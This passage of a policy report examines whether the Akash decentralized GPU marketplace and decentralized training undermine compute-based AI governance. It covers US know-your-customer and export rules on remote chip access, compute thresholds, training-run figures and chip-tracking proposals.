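The US government has proposed such checks. In 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American sellers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the remote rental of servers, storage and networks, verify who opens accounts, in order to combat cyberattacks. In January 2024, the department proposed rules to carry out the order. American IaaS companies and their foreign resellers would have had to identify foreign customers and their beneficial owners, however little compute the customers rented.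 A separate part of the rules, based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

The department had not finished the rules when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reports. The revocation left the 2021 order in place, so the department could still require identity checks, but its plans for them are unclear.

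*Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restates that shipping advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company requires a license even if the company is based outside China. That requirement did not cover renting. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion in which the bureau put cloud computing outside the export rules. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it could not buy without a license.

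The gap began to close in January 2026, when a rule published in the Federal Register attached conditions to some chip exports. It required the recipient to run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to screen out unauthorized remote users, and the applicant to list remote users from China and seven other places.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on chip shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another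 country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers later transfers and changes in how a data center uses its chips. Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, either in one data center or across several linked ones. Even if all 249 GPUs on Akash in June 2026 had been H100s rented by a single Chinese company, the total would have been below 4 million. Akash's providers also probably don't count as "linked", because the term refers to facilities that share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

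A duty to identify customers usually leaves a seller free to serve them. An export control forbids particular transactions without a license, and the November rule's restrictions depend on what the exporter knows. US export law treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge of it, so a large data center cannot safely avoid asking. In practice, it has to identify its biggest customers and trace their parent companies. The rule gives a small GPU owner much less reason to do so, although US sanctions still prohibit dealings with listed people.

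### Who would check customers on Akash

KYC proposals assume a company that sells compute and can refuse a customer. On Akash, several parties share that role.

The protocol is software and has no legal identity. Developers could change it to accept orders only from wallets with proof of an identity check, much as tenants can already limit their orders to audited providers, but someone would have to issue the proofs. AKT holders could vote for such a change. Making them legally responsible for checking tenants would be difficult, since they are scattered and never deal with tenants, but it is conceivable. In 2023 a US court issued a default judgment under commodities law against Ooki DAO, an organization of token holders that ran a trading protocol.

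Machine owners fit the legal category best because they offer the processing power, control the hardware and can close a lease. But an owner sees only a wallet address and the leases on its own machines, so it cannot easily tell whether a tenant is renting elsewhere under other addresses. A professional operator could pay a service to check identities, but for someone renting out a gaming card, the cost might exceed the earnings.

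Homenode brings Overclock Labs closer to being a provider. Akash Network's *Akash HomeNode* describes an initial design in which the company's core team administers the home machines in regional clusters and receives their earnings before passing them on. The terms require machine owners to give a name, an email address and a wallet address, but not an identity document. By signing up, owners also declare that they are not under US sanctions and do not come from a sanctioned country. Although the market is called "permissionless", people who supply home GPUs to it need the company's permission, because Overclock Labs can close an account for any reason or none.

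Tenants can rent compute through the web console, which accepts a GitHub or Google login and a card, or order it directly from a crypto wallet. Wallets were the only way to pay before the console took cards, as Horn explained in *Introducing: Credit Card Payments in Akash Console*. A wallet order requires tokens and a deposit but not a name. The exchange that sold the tokens may have checked the buyer's identity, but it doesn't learn what compute the buyer rented.

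A card payment is not a KYC check, because the bank knows only the cardholder, who may not be the person using the machine. The console would still be the easiest place to add a KYC check, because it already has user accounts and buys AKT on its customers' behalf, much like a reseller.

An IaaS identity check is less likely to apply to AkashML. The 2021 order covers services that let customers run software they choose, while AkashML's customers only send requests to models it has already installed. A machine owner who checked its tenants would identify AkashML but learn nothing about the people sending the requests.

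If the Commerce Department revived the identity rule, it would probably start with the console and the American professional operators. Orders placed directly from private wallets would be harder to check. The 2024 proposal would not cover a foreign owner renting out its own machines unless that owner was reselling an American service.

### What Akash Forwards would add

Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced a market that will rely more on central systems than the present one. Buyers will be able to fix a price now for GPUs they need in a later month. Each contract will specify a grade of GPU, a region and a delivery month, and daily auctions will set the price. An automated clearing system will stand between buyers and sellers and settle in dollars every day. Only providers whose hardware passes Akash's verification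 will be able to deliver. During the delivery month, validators will check each lease every hour, and if a provider stops providing service, the system will look for a replacement on the ordinary market.

The hourly checks show whether the machine is working, but not who the tenant is or what they are running. An identity check fits more naturally at clearing, because whoever stands between buyer and seller needs to know that both will pay what they owe. Dollar settlement also normally involves a bank or payment company with its own know-your-customer (KYC) duties.

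A pilot for "certified participants" is due in the first quarter of 2027, but Bacudo's account of the launch doesn't define the term. It may only mean that a seller's hardware has passed verification, while for buyers it could mean anything from a credit check to proof of identity.

Financial law may require customer checks before AI law does. The law firm Cahill argues in *The Basis of Intelligence* that an hour of GPU time fits "comfortably" within the US legal definition of a commodity. US law regulates private agreements to deliver a commodity later more lightly than futures contracts, which people often trade without wanting delivery. Akash's Forwards contracts end in delivery, but buyers can resell them beforehand, which makes their legal status less certain. If regulators treated them as futures, the firms handling customers' trades would have to verify those customers' identities.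 Akash's ordinary marketplace would remain open to anonymous wallets. Akash expects to open Forwards to the wider public in the second quarter of 2027, with or without certification.

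## Do decentralized GPU markets undermine compute-based AI governance?

Akash is a market where a tenant often rents a whole server from one provider. Decentralized training is a technique for training one model on machines in many places, connected over the internet. People who worry about "decentralized AI" often mean both, but either can be used without the other. A startup can train a small model on a single Akash server, and a team can do decentralized training by linking GPUs from several ordinary cloud providers.

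The largest AI companies also split training runs across multiple sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this "distributed" training when one organization coordinates several data centers, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. It reserves "decentralised" for runs in which a community supplies the machines and nobody is in charge. Companies split runs partly because it is hard to get enough electricity at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run. Much of the governance debate concerns training across multiple sites, and its conclusions apply to a GPU rental market only with further argument.

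For a market such as Akash, that argument needs four premises:

1. Compute governance relies on a few visible suppliers.
2. Decentralized GPU markets serve customers whom nobody identifies.
3. These markets offer enough suitable compute to matter.
4. Authorities cannot reach them.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge dissertation that discusses Akash by name, comes closest to making the full case that decentralized GPU markets undermine compute-based AI governance. However, Kembery thought such networks were still too small to play a significant role.

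### Reliance on a few suppliers

Kembery gives three reasons why compute suits regulators: training a leading model takes so many chips that few companies can do it, their data centers are hard to hide, and the amount of compute gives a rough early indication of what the model will be able to do. Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware, reports that TSMC of Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and that Samsung and Intel are the only other manufacturers.

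Identity checks at cloud companies rely on a few visible suppliers. Compute thresholds rely on them less, because the duties fall on the developer, whether it trains on Amazon, on Akash or in its own data center. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP.

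A visible supplier could help a regulator check the developer's figures. But Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers to report their own compute, with no independent technical way to verify it. Governments therefore have no such check for Akash to remove, though it could make it harder for them to create one.

### Customers without names

Kembery thought Akash and similar networks were unlikely to adopt KYC checks, since Akash had openly criticized cautious technology policy. Even if one network did, its privacy-minded customers could find another marketplace.

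Akash accepts orders from wallets without asking for a name, but it publishes more about rentals than an ordinary cloud does. Anyone can add up a wallet's chip-hours across all providers, whereas Egan and Heim's scheme relies on private billing records. One person may control several wallets, so a single wallet's total can understate that person's use. But an investigator who connects a wallet to a person, perhaps through the exchange that sold the tokens, can see that wallet's entire rental history.

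It is harder to learn what the tenant ran. Ansari cites classifiers that recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who don't cooperate. Confidential computing also limits what a provider can monitor.

Whether customers would leave over an identity check depends on why they came. Kembery says researchers still need to find out whether customers value anonymity or low prices and short contracts. The tenants Osuri describes, such as the researcher who couldn't get A100s from Amazon, wanted chips they could afford and would probably accept an identity check. People who came for anonymity would not, and they are the ones a regulator would most want to identify.

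### How far Akash's GPUs would go

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ GPU-seconds,

or about 70 million GPU-hours. The EU's threshold takes a tenth of that.

| H100s working as one cluster | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
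| 8 (one typical server) | 99 years | 990 years |
| 249 (every GPU Akash listed in June 2026, if all were H100s) | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

The last row is roughly 10²⁰ operations a second, the size at which President Biden's revoked order would have required companies to report a computing cluster. Cost is another obstacle on Akash. At $2.73 an hour, the top of the company's quoted range, 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $19 million, six times what all tenants spent in 2025.

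These figures could become less reassuring in a few years. A cluster of 1,000 GPUs is plausible, since Akash listed nearly 800 at the end of 2025. Kembery also cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves every 8.4 months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ FLOP would no longer cover it.

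### Why scattered GPUs deliver less

The table's figures are for GPUs working as one cluster, but machines belonging to 61 separate providers don't work that way. In the usual training method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data. After every step, the groups exchange gradients, which are the corrections to the model calculated in that step, and each group applies their average.

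Standard training software runs far more slowly over the internet than in a data center, as Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues explain in *Agora* (2026). Servers in a data center exchange tens of gigabytes a second, while a home connection may upload a few hundred megabits, around a thousand times less. For a model with billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, while a data center completes the whole training step in under a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

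Unreliable and mismatched machines make things worse. Every group waits for the others, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the whole job, and one disconnected machine can halt it. Both problems would arise on Akash.

A method called DiLoCo greatly reduces the traffic between sites by letting each one train alone for up to 500 steps before they combine their results. The sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, which makes training less efficient as the number of sites grows. Epoch AI estimates from the experiments that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and that a run across 10,000 sites might need six times as much compute as a single cluster.

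Another approach gives each participant only a few of the model's layers, so gaming cards can help train a model too big for any one of them. It still needs most participants to send their updates on time. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) reports small simulations that matched the quality of fully synchronized training when 86 percent of updates met the deadline, but quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60 percent did.

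### What decentralized training has achieved

A model's training compute is roughly six operations per parameter for each token of training text, and the compute figures below follow that formula.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants, with up to 112 H100s in all |
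| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with at least eight B200s |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | Only the organizers, with 48 A100s |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Anyone with a suitable GPU |

Covenant-72B used the most compute of the five, about a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, compared it with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent against 65.6), but lower on several tests of common sense. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, wrote that people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024, but that it "might be a bit old fashioned in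 2026".

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its organizers stopped the run after about two days. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents the run as a test of whether the system works and reports about 65 percent of the speed of comparable data-center hardware. Cruz also points out that renting a machine capable of joining the Covenant-72B run costs around $50 an hour, so hardly anyone could take part in that supposedly open run.

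Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular idea of home computers training a model together. Avraham and colleagues trained it for 40 days on 330 machines, mostly consumer GPUs, while participants joined 669 times and left 607 times. Training was 63 percent as efficient as on a centralized H100 system, which is impressive under those conditions, but the model is small. The network behind Covenant-72B has since hosted Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which has only 10 billion parameters.

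At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. Compute for these internet-based runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the internet-based runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted the trends would continue, because the networks would struggle to gather enough chips. The 2026 runs support that doubt, since Covenant-72B used less than twice the compute of Consilience. Still, the volunteer science project Folding@home once had enough computing power to perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, so a popular enough network could conceivably pass the EU's threshold.

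Little of this depends on markets like Akash. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has rented machines through Akash, but ordinary cloud providers offer the same kinds.

### Fine-tuning and running open models

Kembery worried more about people with harmful aims who rent GPUs to build small models or fine-tune existing ones. Ansari reports that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of the original training. Lidin and colleagues needed slightly more than 1 percent to turn Covenant-72B into a chat model. They used 14.8 billion tokens, which works out to about 4,500 H100-hours, or $12,000 at Akash's top price.

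Running a model requires even less. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, so it fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. AkashML already sells access to a model of that size. Jobs like these fit on a single server, so slow links between providers don't matter, and Akash has enough compute for them.

But large clouds can host the same work, where neither the EU's threshold nor the full checks in Egan and Heim's scheme would cover it. Someone with a good gaming graphics card can run smaller models at home. Akash adds anonymity, which may leave investigators with no customer records to request.

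How much that matters depends on what the same person could do without Akash. Kembery argued that governments should protect such platforms from overregulation if research found no real increase in risk from the compute they offer, which might have been true in 2024. Kryś and colleagues also want decentralized AI judged by the risk it adds. They see benefits too, including less concentration of power and the chance to train on private data without handing it to a central company.

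Lower thresholds would catch more of these jobs. But Puri, whom Ansari cites, found that metering compute tightly enough to stop attacks with small models would also disrupt many harmless academic and business projects.

### Whether authorities can reach the market

Kembery expected enforcement to be harder because a provider and its tenant may be in different countries. Kryś and colleagues worry that decentralized training could spread powerful models to more people, cause governments to lose track of who is training them, and make it easier for developers to split a run among several clouds. They also worry that a network without a center might offer no way to shut down a dangerous model. They add that no training protocol had become fully decentralized by 2025.

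Regulators could exert some control over Akash. They can approach Overclock Labs, the company that created it, and professional operators keep their GPUs in data centers with addresses, owners and electricity bills. That control would be incomplete, because validators could keep the marketplace running if Overclock Labs closed, and a US order might not reach a foreign provider. But Kembery's own remedy assumes that authorities can reach such markets. Users who wanted more than a certain amount of compute would have to identify themselves or state their purpose, and governments could shut down platforms that refused to comply, as they do with online drug markets.

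Mueller doubts that compute-based AI governance can work. As Ansari reports the argument, AI compute is "just distributed computing", and governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical position in the literature and accepts that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if decentralized training keeps growing.

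Mueller's argument is persuasive for small jobs, since no government could supervise every machine capable of fine-tuning a model. But rules for the largest training runs only have to cover the places that hold tens of thousands of advanced chips, and those chips come from a handful of manufacturers. Kryś and colleagues add that the new methods change how developers can arrange their compute but not how much they need. They expect the companies with the most GPUs to stay ahead and export controls to remain useful. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) nevertheless finds that distributed training could weaken rules that depend on registering large clusters, although the cost of training this way rises steeply with scale.

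### Tracking the chips

Several proposals would track the hardware instead of the customer. A chip registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction. Ansari thinks this could work soon, partly because fewer than two dozen plants could make such chips in 2023.

Governments could also verify where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Meters inside the chips that count operations are much further off. They would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would then take about four more years before enough chips had them.

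These measures have political drawbacks. A corrupt government could misuse a registry, and countries that import chips may object to foreign control over those chips. The measures also depend on chip manufacturing staying concentrated, and China is spending heavily to become less dependent on the current manufacturers.

A registry could show which Akash provider holds an H100 but not who is renting it, so it would complement identity checks without replacing them. It would probably not cover Homenode's gaming cards, because the proposals concern advanced AI chips.
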